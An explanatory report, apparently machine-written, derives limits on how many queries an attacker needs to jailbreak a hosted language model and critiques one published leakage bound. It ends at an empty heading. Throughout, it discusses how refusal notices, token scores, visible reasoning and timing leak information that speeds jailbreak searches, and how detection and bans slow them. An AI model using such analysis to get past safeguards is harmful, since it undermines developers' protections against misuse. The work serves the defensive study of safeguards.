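# How many attempts does it take to get past an AI model's safeguards? Theoretical limits on black-box search

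## Attempts, feedback and information: the basic terms

Most people use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, over the internet, without having a copy of it. The developer runs the model on its own computers, and users send it a piece of text, called a prompt, and get a reply. Developers prohibit some kinds of help, such as assistance with biological weapons, and add safeguards to their models. A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving prohibited help, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the help anyway.

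An attacker who can only send prompts and read replies has to search for a jailbreak. Each prompt and its reply make one attempt, or query. Working out how long the search must last takes both experiment and mathematics, because probability theory and information theory limit how fast anyone can find something unknown through queries. These limits depend on how much the attacker knows at the start and how much each reply reveals. Most of the disagreement in the field is about these two quantities.

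### The black box and what is in it

Security researchers call this a black-box setting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), describes a black-box attacker as someone who knows nothing about a model's architecture or training data and can only query it and collect its outputs. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training produces) and can calculate directly which changes to a prompt would help.

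For a hosted language model, the black box contains much more than the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible arrangement for a hypothetical developer. A classifier, which is a smaller AI system that sorts text into permitted and prohibited, reads each request and rejects the harmful ones. Requests that pass go to the model, which is itself trained to refuse. A second classifier then reads the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Both classifiers log what they block. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests is suspended, then warned, then banned, and identity checks make it hard to open a new account. Every 24 hours the developer retrains the model and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

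Real deployments look broadly similar. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes refusal training, classifiers and after-the-fact analysis of misuse for Claude Fable 5, which the company first released in June 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists much the same safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, but adds that accounts the company rates as higher risk get a model that refuses a wider range of requests. Two attackers who send identical prompts can therefore face different targets, and one attacker's target can change from one day to the next, whereas much of the mathematics assumes a fixed target.

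### Repetition without learning

Suppose first that the attacker learns nothing from failure and simply tries again. Let p be the success rate per attempt, meaning the probability that one attempt, drawn in some stated way, obtains the prohibited help. One attempt fails with probability 1−p. If the attempts are independent and p stays the same, all N of them fail with probability (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

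1 − (1−p)^N.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 0.01, where each attempt has a 1% chance of success. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, even though no individual attempt is more likely to work. By the same formula, the attacker has a 50% chance after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299. If better safeguards cut p to 0.001, those numbers rise roughly tenfold, to 693 and 2,995. The extra attempts add a lot of work for someone typing by hand, but little for someone who has a script and isn't worried about losing the account.

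The formula helps put published success rates in proportion. Anthropic reported that its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both prompts and replies, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If an attacker's attempts were independent, each with a 4.4% chance of success, 44 attempts would bring the chance of at least one success back to 86%. This result depends heavily on those assumptions. The 4.4% figure is an average over many attacks and does not show how the chance varies between prohibited requests. If the chance on some requests is close to zero, repeating them will not help (the later discussion of chance success covers this variation). An attacker who learns from failures, however, is no longer making independent attempts and may need fewer of them. Nguyen and colleagues give both cautions about their own example.

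Evaluators often report the attack success rate at N, which is the share of prohibited requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Each request counts once, however many of its replies succeed, and the rate can look alarming next to the result of a single-attempt test. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 prohibited requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, and collected 100 replies to each. The attack success rate was 100% under a crude check that looks only for stock phrases of refusal, and 50% under a stricter check that also scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

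### What a reply tells the attacker

Most attackers learn something from the model's replies. Feedback is any information in a reply that can guide the next attempt, and a search that uses feedback is adaptive. The number of attempts a search needs depends heavily on which of three kinds of feedback is available.

The least informative kind of feedback is whether the attacker gets the prohibited help. Even this can be hard to judge. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one jailbreak method scored 96.0% when success meant the absence of refusal phrases and 2.7% under the stricter check; on one of the three models, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English. An attacker without expertise would likewise struggle to tell that a fluent recipe is wrong.

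A refusal signal on any prompt the attacker chooses also has only two values, blocked or not blocked. The attacker can submit a harmless prompt, a borderline one or a fragment of the real request, and learn which side of the safeguard's boundary it falls on. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when a classifier has blocked a request, and passes the request to an older model. The notice is a courtesy to honest users, but it also gives attackers a clear one-bit answer. If a developer rerouted requests silently, attackers would have to guess from the quality of the reply whether they had been blocked, but the change in quality would confuse other users.

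Rich replies contain more than a yes or a no. A partial answer or an explained refusal may hint at what triggered it. Some services also return token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each next word fragment was, and some display the model's reasoning before the answer. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) compares four levels of disclosure: reply text alone, text with the model's raw scores for each token, text with visible reasoning, and all of them together. For the older literature on fooling image and malware classifiers, NIST makes a related distinction between attacks that use a model's confidence scores and attacks that use only its final label.

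As a toy example, suppose exactly one of 1,024 candidate prompts works and the attacker has no idea which. If each reply reveals only success or failure, the attacker has to try the prompts one by one and needs about 512 attempts on average. If each reply instead revealed whether the working prompt was in a half of the list that the attacker had chosen, ten replies would be enough to identify it. Real refusals may be much less informative. A refusal shows that one prompt failed, and it is evidence about other prompts only to the extent that the safeguards treat similar prompts alike.

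### Measuring information in bits

The number ten in that example is a quantity of information. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured the information in a choice among equally likely possibilities as the logarithm of their number. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, a term he credited to the statistician J. W. Tukey. The result of a fair coin toss contains one bit of information. Ten tosses have 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely outcomes, so their result contains ten bits. The identity of one prompt among 1,024 equally likely candidates also contains ten bits.

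When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average is lower. Take a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. Heads would be a surprise worth log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, but the coin nearly always lands tails, which anyone would have predicted and which is worth about 0.014 bits. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives about 0.08 bits per toss. This average is the entropy of the coin: the average number of bits needed to remove the uncertainty about an unknown. For an unknown with two outcomes of probability x and 1−x, the formula is

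H2(x) = x log2(1/x) + (1−x) log2(1/(1−x)),

which MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, calls the binary entropy function. It peaks at one bit when x is one half and falls to zero when the outcome is certain.

The biased coin is a reasonable model of an attack on a strong safeguard. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, learning only whether it succeeded gives the attacker at most 0.08 bits on average, so it takes about a dozen results to match the information from one fair coin toss. In the example of the 1,024 prompts, the first guess yields about 0.011 bits. A refusal signal on a freely chosen prompt can provide much more, because the attacker can choose prompts with close to even odds of refusal and gain almost a full bit from each.

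Replies can also mislead. Suppose that an attacker wants to know whether a certain topic triggers the classifier, thinks yes and no equally likely, and gets an answer that is right 90% of the time. Before the answer the uncertainty is one bit. Afterwards the attacker is 90% sure, and the remaining uncertainty is H2(0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The answer has removed 0.53 bits, and that reduction is the mutual information between the answer and the fact. In symbols, for an observation Z and an unknown T,

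I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z),

where H(T) is the entropy of T beforehand and H(T|Z) is what remains, on average, once the attacker has seen Z. An answer that is right only half the time has a mutual information of zero. Nor do the amounts simply add up: a second independent answer to the same question, again 90% reliable, contributes only another 0.21 bits, because much of the time it confirms what the attacker already believed.

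Kaneko and Baldwin apply this measure to attacks on language models. Z is everything the attacker observes in one reply, T is a property the attacker wants to learn, and I(Z;T) is the leakage, in bits per query. Leakage counts only information about T. A page of text has a large entropy, but the attacker may still learn almost nothing from it about where a jailbreak lies. The maximum leakage also depends on T. If T is whether an attack succeeds, learning it provides at most one bit, while learning which of 1,024 prompts works can provide ten.

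### Four questions about a jailbreak

Someone who says a safeguard "works" or "fails" may be answering any of four questions, and people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

A jailbreak exists if any possible prompt would get past the model's safeguards, whether or not an attacker ever finds it. A model with a 50,000-token vocabulary can receive about 10^94 different twenty-token prompts, so a working prompt could well exist that nobody will ever type. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model, and in the same paragraph that no one had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. The two statements are compatible because the first is about whether jailbreaks exist and the second is about what searches have found so far.

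The query complexity of finding a jailbreak is the smallest number of attempts with which any strategy can reach a stated probability of success. This number is hard to establish by testing because it depends on every possible strategy, including untested ones. If a particular method fails 10,000 times, a better one might still have needed only fifty attempts. Only a proof can establish a lower bound that covers strategies no one has thought of yet, and such proofs rely on assumptions of their own.

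A count of queries doesn't measure how much computation an attacker uses. An attacker may do a great deal of work between attempts, for example by running other models to draft and rank candidate prompts. One of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested, which requires access to a model's weights, submitted only one final reply per request for judgement, but used 250 rounds of optimisation with 512 candidates in each to produce it. Other attackers send thousands of prompts that take almost no computation to write.

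Whether the developer catches the attacker first depends on what the failed attempts look like to the developer. Suppose every failure raises a flag (a record that a safeguard judged the interaction suspicious) and the attacker loses the account after ten attempts. An attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt then has less than a 10% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With unlimited attempts, the same attacker would almost surely succeed. Detection can therefore make a safeguard useful even when the share of attempts it blocks looks poor.

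### Making the search too long or too visible

For severe misuse, developers mostly rely on the effort needed to find a jailbreak and the risk of detection, rather than claiming that no jailbreak exists. Anthropic took this position in May 2025, when it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to Claude Opus 4 to limit help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It planned to make the model harder to jailbreak, detect jailbreaks that got through, and fix the system quickly afterwards. The company said the measures were aimed at universal jailbreaks that would let someone extract a long chain of connected instructions, and were not meant to stop every narrow jailbreak or withhold single, commonly available facts.

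A simple calculation supports that priority. Suppose a weapons project needs answers to fifty prohibited questions, each of which takes a hundred attempts on average. Without a universal jailbreak, the attacker needs about 5,000 attempts, nearly all of them failures that a classifier could log. With one, the attacker has to search only once. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks, where the stakes have recently risen. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

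How long safeguards need to delay an attacker depends on who the attacker is. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm, and they measure the effort of evading safeguards in time, not in queries. Their hypothetical developer hires a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how many prohibited requests each member gets answered and how many hours that takes. Whenever a member would have lost an account, the developer adds the estimated time needed to get around a ban. It then compares the total with the time that novices would plausibly be willing to spend. The safeguards are adequate if few novices would persist that long, even though a determined red team eventually got through.

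All of this assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak independently. Once somebody publishes one that works, everyone else needs only one attempt until the developer fixes the flaw. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in 2026, includes a discoverability rating, which is lowest for a technique that takes months of specialist work to find and highest for one that is already public.

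## What can be proved about any search

Elementary probability gives two lower bounds on query complexity. Both depend on q, the attacker's best prior chance, which is the highest probability of success for any single prompt given what the attacker knows before the search begins. In the earlier example of 1,024 candidate prompts, q is 1/1,024. A good hunch about one prompt would raise q. This report derives both bounds for the jailbreak setting using standard arguments, and closely related derivations have been published for other problems.

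### When every failure looks the same

Suppose the attacker learns nothing from a reply except that the attempt failed, until one succeeds. The attacker sends a first prompt and, if it fails, a second. Since only one kind of failure is possible, the attacker could have chosen the second prompt before sending the first, and likewise the third and all the others. However clever the strategy, it amounts to a list of N prompts written in advance. Each prompt on the list has at most a chance q of working, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So

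P(success within N attempts) ≤ Nq.

Choosing prompts at random doesn't help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed lists and the bound holds for each of them.

The true chance can be much lower than Nq. For example, an attacker might try 90 prompts that each have a 1% chance of working, which makes Nq 90%. If the 90 come from a set of 100 equally likely prompts, exactly one of which works, the attacker succeeds 90% of the time. If the prompts succeed or fail independently, the chance is about 60%, as in the example from Nguyen and colleagues. If all 90 rely on the same suspected flaw, so that they all work or all fail, the attempts after the first add nothing and the chance stays at 1%.

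### When failures differ

Now suppose a failed attempt can return either of two signals, for instance that a classifier blocked the prompt or that the model itself refused. The attacker can let the second prompt depend on the first signal, so there are two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts, and so on. N replies have at most 2^N possible histories, and so lead to at most 2^N different final prompts. Each of those prompts had at most a chance q of working when the search began. The attacker sends only one of them, but the chance that it works can't exceed the sum over all of them:

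P(success) ≤ 2^N·q.

Stopping early doesn't get around the bound, because there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1 prompts that the attacker might send at any point in N attempts.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proved the same inequality for statistics, in one line, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They were worried that analysts who test one hypothesis after another on the same held-back data may end up fitting its quirks. The fixed dataset corresponds to the safeguards, and a misleading result corresponds to a jailbreak. If the earlier outputs can take only a limited number of values, and each value on its own would lead to a bad result with probability at most β, then the overall probability of a bad result is at most β times the number of values. A cryptographic version appears as a lemma in *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making keys from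 fingerprints and other noisy data. An observation with at most 2^λ possible values lowers the min-entropy of a secret by at most λ bits, where min-entropy is log2(1/q) and q is the probability of the secret's most likely value.

Suppose that q is 2^−20, or about one in a million, and that the attacker wants a 90% chance of success. If all failures look the same, Nq must reach 0.9, so the attacker needs at least 0.9 × 2^20, or about 944,000, attempts. If each failure gives the attacker one bit of information, 2^N must reach that same number, so the attacker needs at least 20 attempts. If a developer cuts q by a factor of 1,024, the first bound rises to about 966 million attempts, but the second rises only to 30.

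### Between 20 and 944,000

The second bound is a lower limit, and there may be no strategy that reaches it. Nineteen attempts are certainly too few, but the attacker may need far more than twenty. To succeed in about twenty, the attacker would need nearly a million candidate prompts that each have the full chance q, no two of which would both work, and signals that lead to the right one almost every time. Real refusals may be far less informative than those signals.

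Another count made for this report shows that even a few informative replies can greatly reduce the minimum number of attempts. Suppose one of the two failure signals is rare and appears at most B times during the search. The attacker's history is then determined by when the rare signal appeared, so there are far fewer than 2^N possible histories. With B = 0, the search is a fixed list again and the minimum is 944,000 attempts. With B = 1, the attacker might send any of N(N+1)/2 prompts, and the minimum drops to 1,374. It is 179 for B = 2 and 70 for B = 3. Dwork and colleagues used the same idea to protect held-back data. Their algorithm SparseValidate reveals something about the data only when a hypothesis fails its check, so analysts can run a large number of checks as long as few of them fail.

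Most disagreement about the number of attempts needed concerns where real searches fall between these two bounds. Some researchers focus on how much replies reveal, which determines how close an attacker could get to the lower bound. Others think attackers succeed mainly by making many attempts and learning little from them. A third group emphasizes q and the boundary entropy, which is the attacker's uncertainty about where the safeguard's boundary lies.

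### Fano's inequality

The counting argument treats a signal that is often wrong as if it were perfectly reliable. Information theory can take the errors into account. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe Fano's inequality as the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving that no algorithm can do a task, and arguably still the most widely used. Suppose the target is one of M equally likely possibilities. The attacker sees N replies, each of which can carry at most C bits about the target, and then names one possibility, with a probability of error of at most ε. Then

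N ≥ ((1−ε) log2 M − 1) / C.

The attacker starts with log2 M bits of uncertainty about the target. Someone who knew only the attacker's final answer would need at most one bit to learn whether it is right. If it is wrong, which happens at most a fraction ε of the time, they would need at most log2 M more bits to identify the true target. So at most 1 + ε log2 M bits of uncertainty remain after the search. The replies must have supplied the rest, and N replies supply at most NC bits. Scarlett and Cevher show that the argument also covers adaptive searches, provided that each reply depends only on the target, the current prompt and fresh randomness.

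For about a million targets (M = 2^20), an error rate of 10% and perfectly reliable one-bit replies, Fano's inequality gives a minimum of 17 replies, slightly weaker than the 20 from counting. It gives a stronger bound than counting when the replies are unreliable. A reply that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, as in the earlier example of a classifier and a topic, which raises the minimum to 33.

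Fano's inequality gives a much weaker bound when the attacker will accept a small chance of success. The table compares the bounds for q = 2^−20. The last two columns are for perfectly reliable one-bit signals.

| Chance of success the attacker wants | All failures alike (Nq) | One-bit replies, by counting (2^N·q) | One-bit replies, by Fano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 943,719 | 20 | 17 |
| 50% | 524,288 | 19 | 9 |
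| 1% | 10,486 | 14 | no limit |

A developer worried about a catastrophe may care a lot about attackers with a 1% chance of success, so the last row matters. Scarlett and Cevher list this as a known limitation of the method.

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives a version of the counting bound for unreliable replies. It defines maximal leakage by the largest factor by which an observation can multiply anyone's chance of guessing a secret correctly. A leak of ℓ bits multiplies that chance by at most 2^ℓ, and a reply with k possible values leaks at most log2 k bits. The answer that is right 90% of the time raises the chance of guessing a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers from 0.5 to 0.9. That is a factor of 1.8, so the maximal leakage is 0.85 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of mutual information. This report multiplies q by 1.8 for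 each reply, which gives a minimum of 24 replies in the running example. Fano's inequality gives a higher minimum of 33, but the leakage bound is still useful when the attacker wants only a 1% chance of success, and Fano's inequality is not.

A jailbreak search usually has more than one right answer, and the attacker doesn't need to identify the exact configuration of the safeguards. Scarlett and Cevher give a form of Fano's inequality for this case. Suppose there are M equally likely configurations and any one prompt gets past at most K of them. Then log2(M/K) replaces log2 M. The ratio K/M is the best prior chance q, so the bound becomes ((1−ε) log2(1/q) − 1)/C. With 2^30 configurations and prompts that each get past 2^10 of them, the attacker needs no more information than in the example with 2^20 targets and one right answer. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications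 to statistical estimation* (2013) extends the result to targets that vary continuously, using volumes instead of counts.

### The trouble with free text

The bounds so far are informative because each reply has few possible values. A chatbot, however, replies in free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a 500-token reply can carry up to about 7,800 bits. If C is 7,800, neither the counting bound nor Fano's inequality rules out finding one target among a million after a single reply. This is correct, since a reply could in principle spell out a working jailbreak, but it doesn't help a developer.

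A better bound needs a limit on how much the text reveals about the target. Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem uses the leakage per query, I(Z;T), to show that an attacker needs at least log(1/ε)/I(Z;T) queries to reach an error rate of ε. But they measure leakage as mutual information, which is an average, and two kinds of reply with nearly the same average can differ greatly in value to an attacker.

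Issa and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in which two systems leak information about a random 64-bit secret number. The first reveals the whole number if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the first nine bits. The first system reveals slightly less information on average, about 8.2 bits compared with 9, but it makes the secret much easier to guess. Someone who sees its output can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight, while someone who sees the second system's output has a 2^−55 chance.

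Dwork and colleagues make the same point with a formula. If the chance of a bad event would be δ without any leak, a mutual information of k bits can raise it to k/(2 log2(1/δ)). For δ = 2^−20 and a leak of four bits, that is 10%. If four bits were instead a hard limit, allowing only sixteen possible histories of replies, the chance could not exceed 16 × 2^−20, or about 1 in 65,000. A developer who wants to keep an attacker's success rare therefore needs to limit the worst-case leak as well as the average.

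### How many guesses on average?

Fano's inequality in its simplest form treats all targets as equally likely. Real attackers consider some targets more likely than others, and the average length of a search can then be counterintuitive. In *Guessing and Entropy*, Massey (1994) studied a codebreaker who tries secret keys one at a time until one works. The best strategy is to try the keys from most to least probable. Researchers call the number of guesses this takes the guesswork, and it applies directly to an attacker who learns nothing from failures.

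Shannon's entropy is roughly the average number of questions a guesser needs when any yes-or-no question about the secret is allowed, as *Reducing Guesswork via an Unreliable Oracle* (2017) explains. For a guesser who can only try one value at a time, Massey proved that an entropy of H bits implies an average of at least 2^H/4 + 1 guesses, provided that H is at least 2. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) improves this bound by a factor of up to 4/e, or about 1.5. Massey also showed that entropy puts no upper limit on the average. In one of his examples, there are two million possible values, the first guess is right 99.9% of the time, and the other values share the remaining 0.1% equally. The entropy is only 0.03 bits, but the average number of guesses is 1,001, because when the first guess fails, the search takes about a million more.

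Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, found a quantity that the average does follow. For probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the Rényi entropy of order 1/2 is

H½ = 2 log2(√p1 + √p2 + ...).

The square roots give unlikely values more weight than Shannon's formula does, which suits an average where a few very long searches can outweigh many short ones.

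The average number of guesses is at most 2^H½. The guesser tries values from most to least likely, so for every value y that comes before x, the ratio √(p(y)/p(x)) is at least 1. For x itself, the ratio equals 1. The position of x in the list is therefore at most the sum of these ratios over all values. Multiplying that sum by p(x) and adding up over every x gives (√p1 + √p2 + ...)^2, which is 2^H½. Arikan proved that with M possible values the average is at least 2^H½ divided by 1 + ln M. *Comments on "An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding"* (Boztas, 1997) later improved the upper bound by a factor of two.

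Suppose an attacker has a hunch that is right with probability 1/2, and if it is wrong, the target is equally likely to be any of 2^40 others. The Shannon entropy is 21 bits: one bit for whether the hunch is right, plus 40 bits half of the time. A choice among 2^21 equally likely targets has the same entropy, and searching them would take about a million guesses on average. In the attacker's case, half of all searches end with the first guess, but the average is about 2^38 guesses, or 275 billion. Massey's lower bound holds here but is about half a million times too low. The Rényi entropy of order 1/2 is about 39 bits, so Arikan's upper bound is 2^39, and Boztas's improvement lowers it to almost exactly the true average.

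According to *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (2012), Shannon entropy gives the average of the logarithm of the number of guesses for long passwords. A few huge values affect this average much less than they affect the average number of guesses. In the example with the hunch, it is about 19 bits, close to the Shannon entropy of 21 bits.

A developer could not tell from any of these averages that half of all attackers get in at the first attempt. Issa and colleagues raise this objection to the expected number of guesses, which "can label obviously insecure systems as secure". The best prior chance, q, is a better warning because here it is 1/2, but the bound Nq overstates the chance of success on later attempts. It would allow a 90% chance of success after two attempts, whereas this attacker would need about 880 billion. A tighter bound adds up the N largest probabilities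 instead of multiplying the largest by N. In the example, this sum is 50% after one attempt and barely higher after a million. To use it, a developer would need to know much more about the attacker's beliefs than a single number.

### What the proofs take for granted

All the bounds need a stated prior, a probability distribution over the ways the safeguards might be set up. It represents what the attacker knows, and the developer can only estimate it. Issa and colleagues separate the chance of a correct guess into two factors: the highest prior probability, which they regard as outside the designer's control, and the leakage, which the designer can limit. A published jailbreak raises q to nearly 1 for everyone who reads it. The bounds are also averages over the prior, so they don't rule out that the safeguards actually in place have a flaw that an attacker finds early by luck.

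The proofs also assume that the target stays fixed during the search. Daily retraining, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, poses little problem for the first bound, which still holds if no prompt's chance of success exceeds q on any day. Retraining may well make the attacker's task harder, since earlier replies become less useful. Conversations are a bigger problem because earlier messages can change how a model treats the next one, so a prompt that is hopeless on its own may work as the tenth message. To cover conversations, q has to be the highest chance of success for any whole conversation, which may be much higher than for any single prompt. Several attackers who share their replies count as one search with a larger N.

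A third assumption is that each reply carries a limited amount of information, and the limit has to cover everything the attacker can observe. The time a reply takes or a change in its style might reveal which safeguard acted, even if the text is a standard refusal. Issa and colleagues cite a case from another field, in which the timing of keystrokes sent over an encrypted connection made the search for a password at least 250 times smaller, a leak of about eight bits through a channel the encryption's designers had not counted. A developer who assumes one bit per reply and overlooks such a channel will overestimate the minimum number of attempts an attacker needs.

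Finally, the proofs assume an attacker with unlimited computation, who can work out the best next prompt from everything seen so far. The bounds also hold for real attackers, who have limited computation and may need many more attempts than the bounds require. Even if some prompt would split the remaining possibilities in half, finding it could be beyond any computer. Cryptographers often prove stronger guarantees by limiting the adversary to a feasible amount of computing time. A proof of that kind for jailbreaks might give a higher minimum number of attempts, though it would need its own assumption about which calculations are infeasible.

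## The view that cost depends on what each reply reveals

For an attacker whose best first attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the elementary bounds give minimums of 944,000 attempts if failures reveal nothing and 20 if each failure reveals one bit. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that the information in each reply determines where a real attacker falls between such extremes. Their paper, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025, gives a formula for converting bits into attempts and tests it on seven models. The experiments suggest that richer replies make attacks much shorter. But the formula doesn't give a true minimum, and the experiments support it less than they seem to.

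### The formula

The formula uses the leakage I(Z;T) introduced earlier, the average number of bits that one observation Z gives about a hidden property T. This property could be the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model will comply with a certain instruction, or a whole text, such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that users don't normally see. If the attacker will accept a probability of failure of at most ε, the theorem claims a minimum of

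N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

attempts. With a leakage of 0.1 bits and a failure rate of 1%, that is 67 attempts. Doubling the leakage halves the number, while cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it. Kaneko and Baldwin intend the theorem to cover adaptive attackers, so they use the leakage of the most revealing prompt. A second theorem says that a good statistical test needs about this many replies and no more, which would make the formula exact up to a constant factor.

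*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025) is an article from MBZUAI, the university in Abu Dhabi where both researchers work. In it, Kaneko recalls that the project coincided with the arrival of DeepSeek's models, which showed users their reasoning, and that he wondered whether this made attacks easier. According to the article, if each reply leaks I bits and a service allows N attempts an hour, an attacker gains at most N·I bits an hour. A developer who wants to show more in each reply could therefore keep total leakage within a limit by allowing fewer attempts.

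### Seven models and four levels of disclosure

The experiments gave attackers three tasks. The first was to extract a hidden system prompt, and the second was to jailbreak the model using requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. The third, called relearning, was to recover articles that the experimenters had made the model forget. Kaneko and Baldwin used three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models for all three tasks, and GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 for the jailbreak task only. Each attacker had one of the four levels of disclosure described earlier, from the reply text alone to the text with token scores and reasoning.

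A non-adaptive attacker kept paraphrasing a prepared instruction until one version worked. Adaptive attackers used two published automated methods that revise a prompt in response to feedback. Every search stopped after 2,000 attempts. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful. The other two tasks required the output to closely match the original text.

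Nobody can read the leakage directly from a model, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained small neural networks to estimate it. They used three estimation methods and kept the highest result.

Kaneko and Baldwin report that attacks took about a thousand attempts when attackers saw only the reply text. Adding token scores cut this to about a hundred, and showing the reasoning cut it to a few dozen. They plotted the logarithm of the number of attempts against the logarithm of the leakage, which is how much information each reply reveals. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the attempts. For adaptive attackers, the average slope for each model lay between −1.03 and −0.97. For non-adaptive attackers, it lay between −0.32 and 0.26, so their attempts hardly fell as leakage rose.

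According to the text, no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but one p-value for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. One such result among so many regressions could easily be chance.

### Testing the formula on a coin

The checks that follow are this report's own calculations. Suppose T is the answer to a yes-or-no question, the attacker thinks yes and no are equally likely, and one reply reveals the answer with certainty. That reply leaks one bit, and one attempt is enough for any error rate. But for an error rate of 1/1,024, the formula requires ten attempts.

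The formula also fails when replies are noisy. Suppose each reply is wrong 40% of the time, independently of the others. Each reply then carries 1 − H2(0.4), or about 0.029, bits of information, where H2 is the binary entropy function. By the formula, reducing the error to 1% takes log2(100)/0.029, or about 229, replies.

A standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, needs far fewer replies. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it for cases where an observer can decide after each observation whether to continue. The observer updates the odds between the two answers after each reply and stops once they are strong enough. In this example, each "yes" multiplies the odds on yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5, so only one answer's lead over the other matters. A lead of 11 gives odds of about 86 to 1, just short of what a 1% error rate requires. A lead of 12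 gives about 130 to 1, or an error rate of 0.8%. The correct answer gains an average of 0.2 per reply, so reaching a lead of 12 should take about 60 replies. The exact average is 59, because a few searches stop when the wrong answer reaches a lead of 12.

Kaneko and Baldwin define their minimum as a fixed number of attempts, so it may be fairer to compare it with another fixed number than with an average. If an attacker collects a fixed number of replies and takes the majority answer, about 133 replies are enough to bring the error below 1%, which is still far fewer than 229.

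### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof begins with Fano's inequality. For a yes-or-no question, an attacker who is wrong at most a fraction ε of the time can have at most H2(ε) bits of uncertainty left, so the replies must have supplied the rest of the original H(T) bits:

N ≥ (H(T) − H2(ε)) / I(Z;T).

The next step of the proof is invalid. It uses the fact that H2(ε) is less than log2(1/ε) to conclude that N·I must be at least log2(1/ε). Replacing H2(ε) with this larger quantity gives only N·I > H(T) − log2(1/ε), which for the coin and an error rate of 1/1,024 means that N·I is greater than −9. The proof's conclusion would require ten bits, although the coin's outcome contains only one. The correct inequality requires about 0.99 bits, which one perfect reply supplies.

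The table compares the figures for a question with two equally likely answers and an error rate of at most 1%.

| Each reply is right | Leakage (bits) | Minimum claimed by Kaneko and Baldwin | Minimum from Fano's inequality | Fixed number that is enough | Average for the sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.029 | 229 | 32 | 133 | 59 |
| 90% of the time | 0.531 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 |
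| 99% of the time | 0.919 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper extends the theorem to targets with many possible values, where the formula does better. For K equally likely values, Fano's inequality requires about (1−ε) log2 K − 1 bits. When K is large enough, this exceeds the formula's log2(1/ε), so the formula is a valid but weak lower bound. With a million possible system prompts and an error rate of 1%, Fano's inequality requires nearly 19 bits and the formula only 6.6. If K stays fixed and ε keeps shrinking, the formula eventually overstates the number of bits needed again.

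For continuous targets, the main text holds the required precision constant as ε approaches zero. Fano's bound then also approaches a constant, so no log2(1/ε) term appears. The appendix makes the required precision proportional to ε, which produces the term, but only because the attacker must then find a more precise answer as ε shrinks.

The proof also wrongly assumes that no attempt by an adaptive attacker can reveal more than the most revealing prompt would have revealed at the start. Later attempts can reveal more because the value of a question depends on what the attacker already knows. For example, a secret might consist of a ten-bit room number and a ten-bit door code. The attacker can ask for one bit of the room number at a time, or name a room and receive the whole code if the room is right. At the start, naming a room reveals only about 0.02 bits on average, so the most revealing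 question reveals one bit. By the proof's reasoning, eleven questions can reveal at most eleven bits, but they can reveal all twenty if the first ten find the room and the eleventh gets the code. *Daydreaming* (2026), a paper about attacks on AI agents, avoids this problem by defining leakage as the most that one call can reveal after any history and under any beliefs.

The final conference version still contains the theorem. A brief search in October 2026 found no correction, published reply or independent replication. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a paper on extracting private data, uses the formula as an established minimum.

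### Mutual information and KL divergence

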